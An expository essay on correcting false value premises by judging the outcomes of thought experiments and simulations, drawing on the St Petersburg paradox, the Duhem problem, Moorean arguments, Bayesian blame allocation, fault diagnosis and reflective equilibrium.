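# Correcting false value premises by judging simulated outcomes

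## How a rejected outcome can lead back to a value

One way to test a claim about what is good or fair is to suppose that people acted on it, work out what would happen, and judge whether the result is acceptable. Philosophers do this with imagined cases, economists with models of saving and taxation, and computer scientists with machines that pursue a written goal in a simulated world. When the result looks plainly unacceptable, either that judgement is mistaken or something in the reasoning is, sometimes the claim about value itself. People can then correct the claim without first living by it. The method is old, and it is easy to misuse because a bad result can have several causes and because a mistaken value may do no visible harm for a long time.

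The procedure takes four steps.

1. State a value premise, that is, an assumption about what is good, fair or worth pursuing, precisely enough for something to follow from it.
2. Derive an outcome. This nearly always takes factual assumptions too, which concern how the world works. The derivation may be an imagined case, a calculation on paper or a computer model, and all of these count as simulation.
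3. Judge the outcome acceptable or unacceptable. This judgement is the verdict. An outcome that those who judge it find plainly unacceptable is an absurd outcome.
4. Trace a bad verdict back to one of the assumptions, and revise that assumption.

Brun (2017), in *Thought Experiments in Ethics*, divides thought experiments in much the same way, into a scenario with a question, a result, and an argument from the result to a conclusion about some target. One of his examples comes from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. You wake to find that someone has connected your body to a sick violinist's, and she will die unless she stays connected for nine months. May you disconnect yourself? If the verdict is that you may, it counts against the premise that one person's right to life always outweighs another's right to decide what happens to their own body. But Brun points out that one can also use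 the verdict against the tacit assumption that a right to life includes a right to be kept alive.

Another option at the fourth step is to keep every assumption, give up the verdict and accept the outcome. Philosophers call this biting the bullet. Many of them allow both principles and judgements about cases to be revised until they fit together, a state they call reflective equilibrium.

### The St Petersburg game

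An eighteenth-century gambling puzzle illustrates all four steps with numbers. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first head comes on toss n, the player receives 2ⁿ ducats, so a head on the first toss pays 2 ducats, on the second 4, and on the third 8. How much is it worth paying to play?

Mathematicians of the time took for granted the value premise that a gamble is worth its expected payment, which is the sum of each possible payment multiplied by its probability. The moral argument for it was that if two people face identical risks, neither has any reason to expect his desires to be better fulfilled than the other's, so nothing about the people should affect the gamble's price.

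The derivation is short. The first head comes on toss n with probability 1/2ⁿ, and the payment is then 2ⁿ, so each possible length of game contributes exactly one ducat:

(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

The sum has no limit, so the premise implies that a player should pay any finite price for one game, even everything he owns. Yet three games in four pay no more than 4 ducats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The St. Petersburg Paradox* notes that nobody has derived a contradiction, only a price that "seems absurd". The case against the premise therefore rests entirely on the judgment that such a price is absurd. An older version of the entry cites Ian Hacking's estimate that "few of us would pay even $25 to enter such a game".

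Nicolas Bernoulli posed the problem in 1713, and his cousin Daniel made it famous in a paper for the Academy of Sciences in St Petersburg, *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (Bernoulli 1738, in English 1954). Daniel blamed the value premise. He argued that money matters to a person for its utility, meaning the benefit he gets from it, and that a thousand ducats benefit a pauper more than a rich man. He proposed that a small gain adds utility in proportion to the gain and in inverse proportion to what the person already owns. If wealth is x and utility is y, then dy = b dx/x for some constant b. This makes utility a logarithm of wealth, so every doubling of a fortune adds the same amount of utility.

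For a player who owns nothing else, the expected utility of the game is now

(1/2) log 2 + (1/4) log 4 + (1/8) log 8 + … = log 2 × (1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + …) = 2 log 2 = log 4

so the game is worth exactly as much as 4 ducats in hand. (Bernoulli's own version starts at one ducat instead of two. Every payment in it is half as large, and he gets 2 ducats.) This is a limiting case and not a price for any real person, since Bernoulli counted even a beggar's ability to beg as wealth. The value rises slowly with the player's means. In his half-size version it is about 3 ducats for someone who owns ten, 4 for someone who owns a hundred and 6 for someone who owns a thousand.

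The other diagnosis keeps the value premise and rejects the factual assumption that the bank can pay any sum. A first head on the fortieth toss would require it to pay more than a trillion ducats. If the bank can pay at most 2²⁰ ducats, a little over a million, the first twenty tosses still contribute one ducat each to the expected payment. All longer games pay the same 2²⁰ ducats and have a combined probability of 1/2²⁰, so together they add one more. The expected payment is then 21 ducats, and someone can still hold that a gamble is worth its expected money.

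A 1728 letter by the Geneva mathematician Gabriel Cramer, which Bernoulli prints at the end of his paper, shows how close the two diagnoses can be. In a single sentence, Cramer supposed that any sum above 2²⁴ ducats would give him no more pleasure than 2²⁴ itself "or, better yet, that I can never win more than that amount". The first supposition is about what money is worth to him and the second is about what he can be paid, but under either one the half-size game is worth 13 ducats. He then tried a different premise, that utility grows with the square root of the sum, and got 2.9.

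The French naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon, who had discussed the problem with Cramer in 1730, added another suspect. A healthy man of fifty-six, he reasoned, gives no thought to dying within the next twenty-four hours, although mortality tables put the odds at about one in ten thousand. Any chance as small as that should therefore count as zero. Under the 2ⁿ payments, the revisions give these values:

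| What changes | Worth of the game, in ducats |
|---|---|
| Nothing | no finite limit |
| Utility is the logarithm of wealth (no other wealth) | 4 |
| Utility is the square root of the payment | 5.8 |
| Chances below 1 in 10,000 count as zero | 13 |
| The bank can pay at most 2²⁰ ducats | 21 |

All four finite figures are below Hacking's $25, and each is consistent with the judgment that nobody would pay much. We therefore can't tell from the game alone which assumption was false.

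Bernoulli also considered a very poor man who holds a lottery ticket that pays 20,000 ducats or nothing, with equal probability. On the old premise the ticket is worth 10,000 ducats, so he should refuse an offer of 9,000. Bernoulli thought the poor man would be well advised to sell, and that a rich man would be ill advised not to buy. A limit on the bank's funds doesn't explain this, because a bank can pay 20,000 ducats, and neither does ignoring small probabilities, because the chance of winning is one half. In another of his cases, a Petersburg merchant expects goods worth 10,000 rubles by a route on which five ships in a hundred sink, and an insurer asks 800 rubles to cover them. The expected loss is only 500 rubles, so on the old premise nobody should ever buy the insurance. With logarithmic utility, it is worth buying for any merchant with less than about 5,043 rubles in other wealth,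 and an insurer with more than about 14,243 rubles also gains by selling it.

Later experimenters offered people versions of the game with different maximum payments, and people put the same price on every version that allowed more than six tails in a row. Players who valued the game at its expected money and worried only about whether the bank could pay would have paid one ducat more for each further toss allowed. The equal prices fit Bernoulli's premise, under which the long games add almost nothing to the value, but they fit Buffon's neglect of small chances at least as well.

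The logarithm may still be the wrong measure of money's value. Bernoulli mentioned a rich prisoner who needs another 2,000 ducats to buy his freedom and who will value them more than a poorer man does. An older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry objects that on his scale the step from $2 to $4 matters as much as the step from $512 to $1,024. The revised premise can also be tested by the same procedure. In 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger showed that the expected logarithm is infinite too if the prizes are larger, such as 4, 16, 256, 65,536 ducats and so on, each the square of the one before. Someone who rejects that outcome has to revise the premise again, perhaps by putting an upper limit on utility.

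Nicolas Bernoulli's 1732 reply to his cousin seems to me the most interesting response for a study of values, though economists rarely repeat it. He did not object to the new rule for a man weighing his own prospects, but he thought the case was different for a third person, something like a judge, who has to value the players' prospects "in accord with equity and justice".

The old premise expressed two claims in the same words, that expected money is the prudent price and that it is the fair price. The absurd outcome is evidence against the first claim, but it is much less clear that it is evidence against the second.

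### What a simulation contributes

Buffon tested the game by having a child toss a coin through 2,048 games, with payments of 1, 2, 4 écus and so on. He reported a total of 10,057 écus, or 4.9 a game, which would be 9.8 under the doubled payments. In English translation, his counts are 1,060 games that paid one écu, 494 that paid two, 232 that paid four, 137 that paid eight, 56 that paid sixteen, 29 that paid thirty-two, 25 that paid sixty-four, 8 that paid 128 and 6 that paid 256. These add up to 2,047 games and 10,056 écus. Adding one game at one écu corrects both totals, so the error is probably in the first count.

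No game in the trial went past the ninth toss. About four of the 2,048 games should have done so, and the chance of seeing none is roughly one in fifty, so Buffon's average came out a little low. A larger problem is that no number of games would have given him a stable average. Under the 2ⁿ payments, 2ᵏ games yield about k ducats each, which is eleven for Buffon's 2¹¹ games and twenty for a million. Buffon saw this and answered that a million games at two minutes each would take more than thirteen years of six-hour days (actually nearly sixteen). *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox* (2010), a survey of the literature with an experiment, adds that long simulations hardly ever show a run of more than twenty tosses. The infinite value comes entirely from games so rare that nobody sees them. A person who knew only Buffon's results would conclude that the game's expected payment was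 ten ducats, find that price reasonable, and never suspect the premise.

Algebra and coin-tossing both answer the question by drawing out the consequences of the assumptions, though they differ in the range of problems they can handle. In *Why Monte Carlo Simulations are Inferences and not Experiments*, Beisbart and Norton (2012) defend this view for computer simulations that use random draws. Such a program may look like an experiment because its user waits to see the result, but they argue that it yields knowledge only by inference from assumptions the programmer built in. Someone who repeats Buffon's trial on a computer learns nothing about coins, because they wrote the probability of one half into the code. Other philosophers prefer to call simulations stand-ins for experiments. Whichever description one prefers, if the derivation is valid and the outcome really is unacceptable, at least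 one of the assumptions is wrong, and the user can look for it in the code.

Mayo-Wilson and Zollman (2021), in *The computational philosophy*, list six uses of thought experiments in philosophy. Philosophers use them to elicit normative intuitions (judgements about a case that are not inferred from a stated principle), support claims about what would happen under other conditions, explore what follows from what, illustrate what is possible, pick out the factors that explain something, and trace how social or physical systems change. Mayo-Wilson and Zollman argue that a computer simulation can do better than imagination for every use except the first, about which they write, "No simulation will tell us whether abortion is moral."

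Their reading of Kant illustrates the difference between a prediction and a verdict. Kant asks what would happen if everyone broke promises when it was convenient, and concludes that promising would disappear because nobody would believe a promise any more. This is a prediction about a complicated social system, and it could be false. A reader may also feel that a world without promises would be bad. That is a verdict, and it would remain one however accurate the prediction became.

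Kant's prediction also depends on assumptions he didn't write down. Anyone who programs it has to decide what makes breaking a promise convenient, who hears about a broken promise, how long people remember it, and how they revise their trust. Mayo-Wilson and Zollman emphasize this, since a program won't run until such assumptions are stated. If promising survives after a small change in memory or gossip, the bad outcome came from a factual assumption and is little evidence about the morality of breaking promises.

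People are worst at imagining outcomes when many people react to one another. Mayo-Wilson and Zollman describe the economist Thomas Schelling's model of housing, in which people of two types live on a checkerboard and move if fewer than a third of their neighbours are of their own type. Once everyone has finished moving, about three-quarters of the average person's neighbours are of their own type, even though the preference is mild and many would think it harmless. According to one model of the 2010 polio outbreak in Tajikistan, vaccinating a wider age range of children would have made almost no difference, which most people would not guess. In both cases, someone who judged the preference or policy by its imagined result would have judged the wrong result.

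However, the housing model contains nothing that makes a segregated city worse than a mixed one. The user makes that judgment. One could add code that scores each city and labels low scores unacceptable, but the scoring rule would be another value premise that needs the same test. One could also survey people and write code that predicts their judgments, but that would leave open whether those judgments are trustworthy. Mayo-Wilson and Zollman take no position on whether normative intuitions are reliable.

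### Conditions for success

The procedure can remove a false value only if the false premise produces a visibly bad outcome, the verdict on that outcome is reliable, and people blame the right assumption.

The premise about expected money met the first of these only because somebody thought of an extreme game. Bernoulli noted that his rule and the old one give almost the same answer when the stakes are small compared with the player's fortune. Mathematicians who considered only dice games at a ducat a throw could have used the false premise for centuries without getting a noticeably wrong answer.

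Reliability is harder to establish, because people might put a low price on the game out of good sense about money or because they fail to grasp what a one-in-a-million chance of a million ducats amounts to. If they fail to grasp it, their verdict is no evidence against the premise. Brun cites an experiment on imagined runaway trolleys in which skin colour influenced the judgements of people who were strongly committed to the view that it is morally irrelevant. They would have rejected that influence had they noticed it, and revising their principle to suit their verdicts would have made the principle worse.

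Correctly judging an outcome absurd doesn't show which premise is false. A mathematician who rejected only the assumption that the bank has unlimited money would have valued the St Petersburg game at a reasonable 21 ducats, but would still have advised the poor man to refuse 9,000 ducats for his lottery ticket.

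## Which assumption the rejected outcome counts against

Suppose a value premise V and a factual assumption F together imply that an outcome O is acceptable, and people judge O unacceptable. If they are right, at least one of V and F is false, but logic alone doesn't determine whether that is V, F or both. In practice, F also stands for many assumptions, including that whoever worked out the consequences made no mistake.

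The French physicist Pierre Duhem described this predicament in physics at the start of the twentieth century, and philosophers call it the Duhem problem. *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discusses one of his examples. Physicists who thought that light was a stream of particles had derived that it should travel faster in water than in air, but Foucault's experiment indicated the opposite. Duhem held that this exposed an error somewhere in their system but did not show that light isn't made of particles, because the prediction also relied on assumptions about how water and air act on the particles. He thought that physicists who were committed enough to the particle theory could have kept it by changing those other assumptions.

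Müller (2020), in *Neopragmatist epistemology for ethics and the sciences*, applies the problem to ethics with an example. Suppose people believe that their gardener is morally faultless and that killing a human being is always wrong, which together imply that he has not killed the cook. If someone then sees him do it, they must accept either that he is not faultless or that some killings are permissible. Now suppose instead that nobody saw the killing and a detective has circumstantial evidence against the gardener. People who are sure enough of both moral beliefs can conclude that the detective is mistaken. A value premise can therefore be credible enough to justify rejecting a factual claim, and someone who dislikes what a model recommends may reasonably suspect the model first.

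### Keeping the verdict or accepting the outcome

A reasoner can also keep both V and F and accept the outcome. Whether that is sensible depends on how credible the verdict is compared with the assumptions it contradicts.

The philosopher G. E. Moore made a famous comparison of this kind. He held up his hands to argue against the view that there is no external world. If there were no external world, he would not have hands, but he does have hands, so there is an external world. In reply to one sceptical argument, he said only that he was more certain that he knew he was looking at a pencil than he was of any of the argument's assumptions. He didn't identify the faulty step in the sceptics' reasoning.

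In *Moorean Arguments and Moral Revisionism*, McPherson (2009) calls an argument Moorean if it rejects a surprising thesis because the thesis implies that a true piece of common sense is false. His example from ethics is an argument against error theory, the view that moral claims attribute properties such as wrongness to acts and that nothing has such properties. If error theory were true, torturing innocent children for fun would not be wrong. It is wrong, so error theory is false. Rejecting a simulated outcome has the same form, with the conjunction of V and F as the surprising thesis and the verdict on O as the common sense.

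The philosopher Thomas Kelly has proposed a natural rule for such conflicts, which is to keep the common-sense claim if that is more reasonable than keeping all the premises against it. McPherson replies that the rule is little help in hard cases, because people still need a way to tell which is more reasonable. How confident they feel is an unreliable guide, since people are often confident of what they wish were true. A believer in astrology may be so sure of it that no evidence would change his mind, but McPherson thinks a Moorean defence of astrology should still fail.

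His own suggestion is that Moore's argument gets whatever force it has from indirect evidence. Two diners who work out different shares of a bill needn't check the arithmetic if both know that one of them is much better at it. McPherson lists five kinds of indirect evidence and finds that they favour Moore's hands more strongly than they favour the moral judgement:

| Evidence | "I have hands" | "Torturing innocent children for fun is wrong" |
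|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the claim | Very high | Very high |
| Support for the opposing theory outside philosophy | Almost none | Some, from people who think it clear-eyed |
| Beliefs that the opposing theory would overturn | Nearly all beliefs about the world | Moral beliefs |
| Conflict between the opposing theory and ordinary or scientific ways of finding things out | Deep | Slight |
| Credible explanations of why people would believe the claim even if it were false | Hardly any | Many |

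The last row matters most to McPherson. People adjust their values to excuse what they want to do, as when a union leader changes his views after a promotion to management. Powerful groups also have an interest in what others believe. McPherson discusses one account on which people think harming is worse than failing to help because everyone gains from a ban on harm, while a duty to help would burden the rich without benefiting them. He claims that the number and credibility of such explanations should lower our trust in moral judgements generally, not that the explanations are correct.

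He also describes a man who hears for the first time that a brick is mostly empty space, knocks on it and concludes that physics is wrong. The man is very confident, and most people of his time would agree with him. But accepting the physics would require him to change only his beliefs about solidity, physics has better methods, and he has probably confused being solid with having no visible holes.

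Fuqua's *Ethical Mooreanism* (2021) takes the other side, arguing that some moral claims share enough with Moore's to outweigh the combined premises of any sceptical argument against them. The dissertation *Metaethical Mooreanism* replies to McPherson and also objects that explaining moral beliefs away by evolution requires a long list of controversial premises. The length of the list matters because five independent premises with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of only 0.59. But McPherson needs the debunking explanations only to be credible, so the objection is weaker against McPherson's argument.

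A simulated outcome usually puts much less at stake than a dispute over whether anything is wrong at all. Accepting the outcome may mean giving up only one verdict, and in that case someone defending the verdict can't argue that all the others would have to go too. The possible sources of error also differ from one verdict to the next. McPherson's *A Moorean defense of the omnivore?* considers a meat-eater who answers the philosophers Tom Regan and James Rachels in Moore's way, by holding on to the belief that eating meat is permissible. The meat-eater wants to keep eating meat, which would explain his belief whether or not it is true. Hardly anyone has a comparable motive for believing that torture is wrong.

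### Dividing the blame by probability

A reasoner who can assign probabilities to the assumptions can make the comparison exact. Suppose someone gives V a probability of 0.8 and F a probability of 0.9, and regards them as independent. Each can be true or false, so there are four possible combinations.

| V | F | Before the verdict | O is certainly unacceptable | People reject O but may be wrong |
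|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.72 | 0 | 0.46 |
| True | False | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| False | True | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| False | False | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

If O is certainly unacceptable, the combination in the top row is impossible. The other three had a total probability of 0.28, so dividing each by 0.28 makes them add up to one. The probability of V falls from 0.8 to about 0.29, and that of F from 0.9 to about 0.64. V and F are also no longer independent, because confirming F would now show that V is false.

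The last column allows for mistaken verdicts. Suppose people reject O with probability 0.2 if V and F are both true, and with probability 0.6 otherwise. Multiplying each starting probability by the matching rejection probability gives 0.144, 0.048, 0.108 and 0.012. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.312, gives the column. The probability of V now falls only to about 0.62, and that of F to about 0.81. The most probable combination is still that both assumptions are true. If they are, the people who rejected O were wrong and the reasoner should accept it.

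Only the ratio of the two rejection rates affects the result. The ratio here is three, and it would have to exceed six for V to be more likely false than true. If people reject O with probability 0.6 whether or not the assumptions are true, their verdict is no evidence about the assumptions. How well real verdicts separate good outcomes from bad is an empirical question, which a later section discusses along with very large populations.

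In this example, V was less probable than F at the start and lost more. The less probable assumption does not always lose more, as Dorling (1982) shows in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, using the slow acceleration of the moon. Because of a mathematical error by Laplace, astronomers first thought that Newton's theory explained the acceleration. When Adams corrected the error, the theory no longer fitted, and astronomers blamed a further assumption, that tidal friction and other influences on the earth's rotation were too small to matter. In one version of the calculation, Dorling starts with a probability of 0.6 for Newton's theory and 0.9 for the further assumption. After the correction, Newton's theory falls to 0.56 and the further assumption to 0.07.

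The more probable claim became improbable because nearly every serious rival to Newton's theory also failed to predict the moon's acceleration. Dorling estimates that only about two per cent of these rivals, weighted by how plausible astronomers found them, would have predicted an acceleration of the right kind. Giving up Newton's theory would therefore have explained very little, whereas tidal friction could explain the discrepancy under both Newton's theory and its rivals.

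The same can happen with values. Suppose O is certainly unacceptable, but nine-tenths of the probability that V is false belongs to rival value premises that would also make O acceptable if F were true. The probability in the third row then shrinks from 0.18 to 0.018 before the division. V falls only to about 0.68, while F drops from 0.9 to about 0.15. For example, if a flood model implies that a town should build no defences whether the planner cares about total benefit, equality or the worst-off residents, the planner should suspect the model.

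Dorling thinks that theories in the social sciences usually have less protection against failed predictions. Marx predicted that workers' living standards would fall under capitalism, but they rose, and it was easy to find plausible rival theories that predicted the rise. A critic of a value premise can always write down a rival that forbids the outcome, but the rival lowers V's probability only to the extent that it was already credible.

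### Narrowing the blame with several simulations

Engineers have the same problem when a machine misbehaves and any of several parts could be responsible. In 1987 the computer scientist Raymond Reiter proposed a general theory of this problem in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*. Given a description of how a system should behave and an observation that conflicts with that description, the theory is used to find the components whose failure would explain the conflict.

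*How should I compute my candidates?* (2022) defines a conflict as a set of components that cannot all be working, given what people know about the system. It defines a minimal diagnosis as a set of components that includes at least one member of every conflict, but would not if any one component were removed.

Course notes from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County give the example of a circuit of five logic gates that adds three binary digits. Given 1, 0 and 1, it should output 10, which is two in binary, but it outputs 01, so both digits are wrong. Gates X1 and X2 determine the right-hand digit, so at least one of them is faulty. X1, A2 and O1 should together have made the left-hand digit a 1, so at least one of those three is faulty. The minimal diagnoses are X1 alone, X2 with A2, and X2 with O1.

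Assumptions can take the place of gates in this kind of diagnosis. If the value premise V and the factual assumption F₁ lead to one unacceptable outcome, and V and F₂ lead to another, the conflicts are {V, F₁} and {V, F₂}. Either V is false, which explains both outcomes, or F₁ and F₂ are both false. If the assumptions are independent, and the probability of being true is 0.8 for V and 0.9 for each factual assumption, one certain rejection lowers the probability of V to 0.29 and two lower it to about 0.04.

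The explanation with the fewest errors is not necessarily the best. If V starts with a probability of 0.99 and each of the two factual assumptions with 0.5, V still has a probability of 0.96 after both rejections, because it is much more likely that both factual assumptions are false than that V is.

The sharp fall in V to 0.04 also depends on F₁ and F₂ being independent. If they come from the same economic theory and are either both true or both false, the second simulation adds no evidence and V stays at 0.29. If both simulations use the same population forecast, an error in that forecast alone could explain both conflicts. The verdicts could also be wrong. Someone who rejects both outcomes because he cannot grasp large numbers has made the same mistake twice, and correcting it would remove the evidence against every assumption.

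The most useful second simulation therefore keeps V and changes as much else as possible. Bernoulli's lottery ticket did this for the St Petersburg game, which ruled out two other possible explanations, the bank's funds and the tiny probabilities. It is easy to leave an assumption off the list of those that might be at fault. Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson found that even Reiter's algorithm, as first described, could miss some diagnoses.

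### Giving up what one holds least firmly

The result of the probability calculation depends on the reasoner's starting probabilities. Someone who starts with V at 0.99 instead of 0.8, and F still at 0.9, ends up with V at about 0.91 and F at about 0.08 after rejecting the same outcome with certainty. Both reasoners have followed the rules, but they blame different assumptions. Economists who reject the very high savings rates that are optimal in some models have similarly disagreed about which assumption to blame.

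The theory of belief revision describes such choices without numbers. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson set it out in 1985, in *On the Logic of Theory Change*. A reasoner who has to stop believing something looks at the largest parts of their beliefs that do not imply it, selects the best, and keeps what the selected parts have in common. Suppose someone believes V, F, and that V and F together make O acceptable. To stop believing that O is acceptable, the logic allows them to drop any one of the three beliefs and keep the other two.

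Gärdenfors and Makinson later represented the selection as an ordering of beliefs by entrenchment, which is roughly how unwilling the reasoner is to give each one up. When at least one of two beliefs has to go, the reasoner drops the less entrenched one, or both if they are equally entrenched. The 1985 theory also requires every revision to accept the new information. If that information is that O is unacceptable, a reasoner who follows this rule can never accept O, though later versions let the reasoner reject the information.

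A more entrenched belief is not necessarily more likely to be true. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine thought that people faced with awkward evidence make the smallest change they can to their least central beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a belief's centrality on his view seems to be no more than people's reluctance to revise it.

Such reluctance can be reasonable. A physicist who seems to see energy disappear looks for a form of energy she has overlooked. Müller compares her to a pacifist who is convinced that every violent conflict has a peaceful solution and who looks for another proposal when one fails. Müller thinks each should give up their principle only if it repeatedly hinders fruitful responses to experience. But someone with a deeply entrenched false value can behave the same way. As long as each simulation contains a factual assumption that he holds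 less firmly, no number of rejected outcomes will make him revise the value.

### Exceptions and new cases

A reasoner who blames V needs a replacement for it. The easiest one is V with an exception for the rejected outcome. For example, one could say that a gamble is worth its expected payment, except that the St Petersburg game is worth 4 ducats. This exception covers the game but not the lottery ticket or the merchant's insurance, whereas the logarithmic rule covers all three.

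Astronomers learned how much this difference matters from two planets. When Uranus did not follow the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, Adams and Le Verrier kept the theory and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets. They calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Astronomers later tried the same repair on Mercury's orbit and postulated a planet called Vulcan between Mercury and the sun. Vulcan doesn't exist, and the orbit had no satisfactory explanation until Einstein's general theory of relativity. Both repairs removed the original discrepancy on paper. Only Neptune turned up when people looked. (Newton's theory was false in both cases, so even a successful repair does not show that the assumption it saved is true.)

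The violinist from the previous section allows a similar check in ethics. Someone who thinks you may disconnect yourself could keep the premise that a right to life always outweighs control over one's own body, and add an exception for violinists. Or they could say that a right to life doesn't include a right to use another person's body. The second version also implies that a dying patient has no right to take a stranger's spare kidney, whereas the first implies that the patient's claim to it outweighs the stranger's. Most people would agree with the second, which covers this case without mentioning kidneys.

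Suppose two repairs are equally probable, and in a new case the first implies that the outcome is acceptable and the second that it isn't. If people reject unacceptable outcomes with probability 0.6 and acceptable ones with probability 0.2, a single rejection makes the second repair three times as probable as the first. Independent rejections in three such cases make it 27 times as probable. An exception that covers only the original outcome gains no support from that outcome, since its author wrote it to fit.

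Independent evidence is harder to get here than in astronomy. Observers could see Neptune whatever they thought of Newton, but the people who judge the kidney case have often judged the violinist case too, and the same bias may have affected both answers. A better test would ask people who have not heard of the repair to judge cases that its author had not considered.

However, exceptions are not always a bad sign. Moral particularists hold that moral principles never settle whether an act is right. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, their chief reason is that exceptions to principles are common and exceptions to those exceptions are not unusual. In "Killing is wrong except in self-defence", the reason for the exception also covers attackers and weapons that nobody had in mind when they wrote the rule.

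More than one candidate premise can also remain after every new case has been considered. *Scientific Underdetermination and the Analogy to Ethics* draws a parallel between scientific theories that the data cannot distinguish and moral theories that judgements about particular cases cannot distinguish. If two value premises give the same answer in every case, no simulated outcome will count against only one of them.

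## Reflective equilibrium and computer models of it

When a principle conflicts with a judgement, moral philosophers usually look for the change that would bring their views closest to reflective equilibrium, in which principles and judgements fit together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, this is the dominant method in moral and political philosophy, and many philosophers use it without naming it.

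The American philosopher Nelson Goodman proposed the idea of reflective equilibrium in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), for logic rather than ethics. Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, describe it as his account of how to justify inferences and the rules behind them. Goodman thought we amend a rule if it permits an inference we are unwilling to accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to amend. He admitted that this was circular but thought the circularity was harmless.

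John Rawls had already sketched a similar method for ethics in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), and he named it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He started from considered judgements, which people make when they have the ability, the opportunity and the desire to judge correctly. They should know the relevant facts, not be frightened or upset, and not stand to gain from the answer. The meat-eater who is sure that eating meat is permissible fails the last condition.

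Rawls distinguished narrow from wide reflective equilibrium. In the narrow form, a person finds principles that match their initial judgements and makes only small corrections to those judgements. In the wide form, they also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and background theories about, for example, what a person is or how societies work, and any judgement may change as a result. Norman Daniels developed the wide form in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium and Theory Acceptance in Ethics* (1979). Nobody could consider every principle and every argument, so in practice people compare a few.

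When a principle conflicts with a judgement about a particular case, the method can overturn either one. Someone may believe that a judge should do whatever saves the most lives, then realise that this could mean executing an innocent person to calm a mob. Most people would give up the principle. Someone else may believe that the law should forbid only conduct that harms others, and also that it should forbid sex between men. If he can find no harm to others, he can keep the principle and give up his judgement about the law, and most readers will think he should. As with Moore's hands, which side should give way depends on how much else supports each. Rawls treated even his firmest convictions, such as his opposition to religious intolerance, as only "provisional fixed points".

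### What makes a value false

Whether reflective equilibrium can correct a false value premise depends on what it means for a value to be false. Many philosophers think that moral truth is independent of us, as the number of Jupiter's moons is. If they are right, correcting a false premise means replacing it with one that is closer to the truth, and a person whose views all fit together can still fail to do this. Verdicts are then good evidence only to the extent that they are connected with the moral facts.

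Other philosophers think that moral truth is whatever we would endorse after full reflection. On this view, a premise is false if we would eventually give it up. Today's verdicts can still be mistaken, but only if full reflection would overturn them.

This raises the problem of who "we" are. If two people would end up with different values, a premise may be false for one of them and true for the other, or there may be no fact about it that holds for both. If one person could end up with different values depending on which cases she thought of first, there may be no single answer even for her. The philosopher Michael Smith has argued that there are moral truths only if rational inquirers would converge on them. If moral truth is independent of us, a failure to converge means only that at least some of the people who followed the method are wrong.

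### Prejudice and coherence

The oldest complaint about reflective equilibrium is that it merely reshuffles the moral prejudices people start with. Peter Singer raised a version of it in 1974, and Richard Brandt made it in 1979. A slaveholder could begin with judgements that favour slavery, find a principle about natural ranks that accounts for them, and feel more justified than before.

Defenders usually reply that wide reflective equilibrium would test the slaveholder's principle against biology, history and rival moral theories. This helps only if those background theories have some support that does not come from the judgements behind the principle, as Daniels required. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example that fails this condition. Suppose someone is convinced that nobody should be very badly off, and adopts a principle of justice to that effect. She then defends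 the principle with two theories, one that nobody should be badly off except through their own choice, and another that nobody is responsible for their choices. Together these theories support the principle. But if her only reason for believing the second theory is her original conviction, their support adds nothing, because she has used the same judgement twice.

Filtering the initial judgements can also backfire. Rawls set aside judgements that people make with little confidence. If someone with far-right convictions also feels, hesitantly and without being able to explain why, that equality has some merit, the filter removes that judgement and keeps the confident ones. However, the philosopher Michael DePaul emphasises that a person may undergo something like a moral conversion, after which hardly any initial judgement survives, and most accounts of the wide form permit this. This doesn't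 show that people who use the method often change in this way, which is a question for the psychological experiments discussed later.

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath raised a related objection in *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010). They imagined someone whose considered judgements include the belief that people are morally required to kill at random now and then. He might follow the method without a mistake and still hold this belief at the end, and it would still be unreasonable. Admitting only judgements that are justified to begin with would exclude his, but then much of the justification would come from whatever justified those judgements before anyone looked for an equilibrium.

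Many defenders reject such a filter because they think people should decide what counts as justified during the process, with all the relevant theories in view. This is a better answer if moral truth is what we would endorse on reflection than if it is independent of us. Gambling shows why, since a man who expects heads after five tails may believe the general rule that runs of luck soon even out and make many particular judgements that agree with it. Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett pointed out in 1980 that such a man could be in perfect equilibrium. He is still wrong about the coin, as we can show by tossing coins and counting. Nobody can check the random killer's belief that way, so anyone who calls it false is relying on other moral judgements.

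A defender of reflective equilibrium can accept all this and say that no rival method does better. Any argument against random killing also starts from something its author finds credible. But if the alternatives share the weakness, that gives us no reason to think an equilibrium is probably true, and a person who reaches one has less reason for confidence than the word "equilibrium" suggests.

### Practical equilibrium

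Ben Eggleston proposed an alternative to reflective equilibrium in *Practical Equilibrium* (2010). He agreed that a moral theory should be judged partly by its consistency with people's intuitions, but thought we should also give weight to whether, by the theory's own standard, it is good that people have those intuitions.

Utilitarianism seems to imply that a judge should frame an innocent person if this would save more lives. Nearly everyone recoils at this, and in reflective equilibrium their reaction counts against the theory. But a utilitarian can welcome the reaction, because judges who are willing to consider framing the innocent will usually misjudge the benefits, and courts work better if judges find the idea unthinkable. In practical equilibrium, utilitarianism's support for the reaction counts in its favour, so the verdict about framing counts less heavily against the theory.

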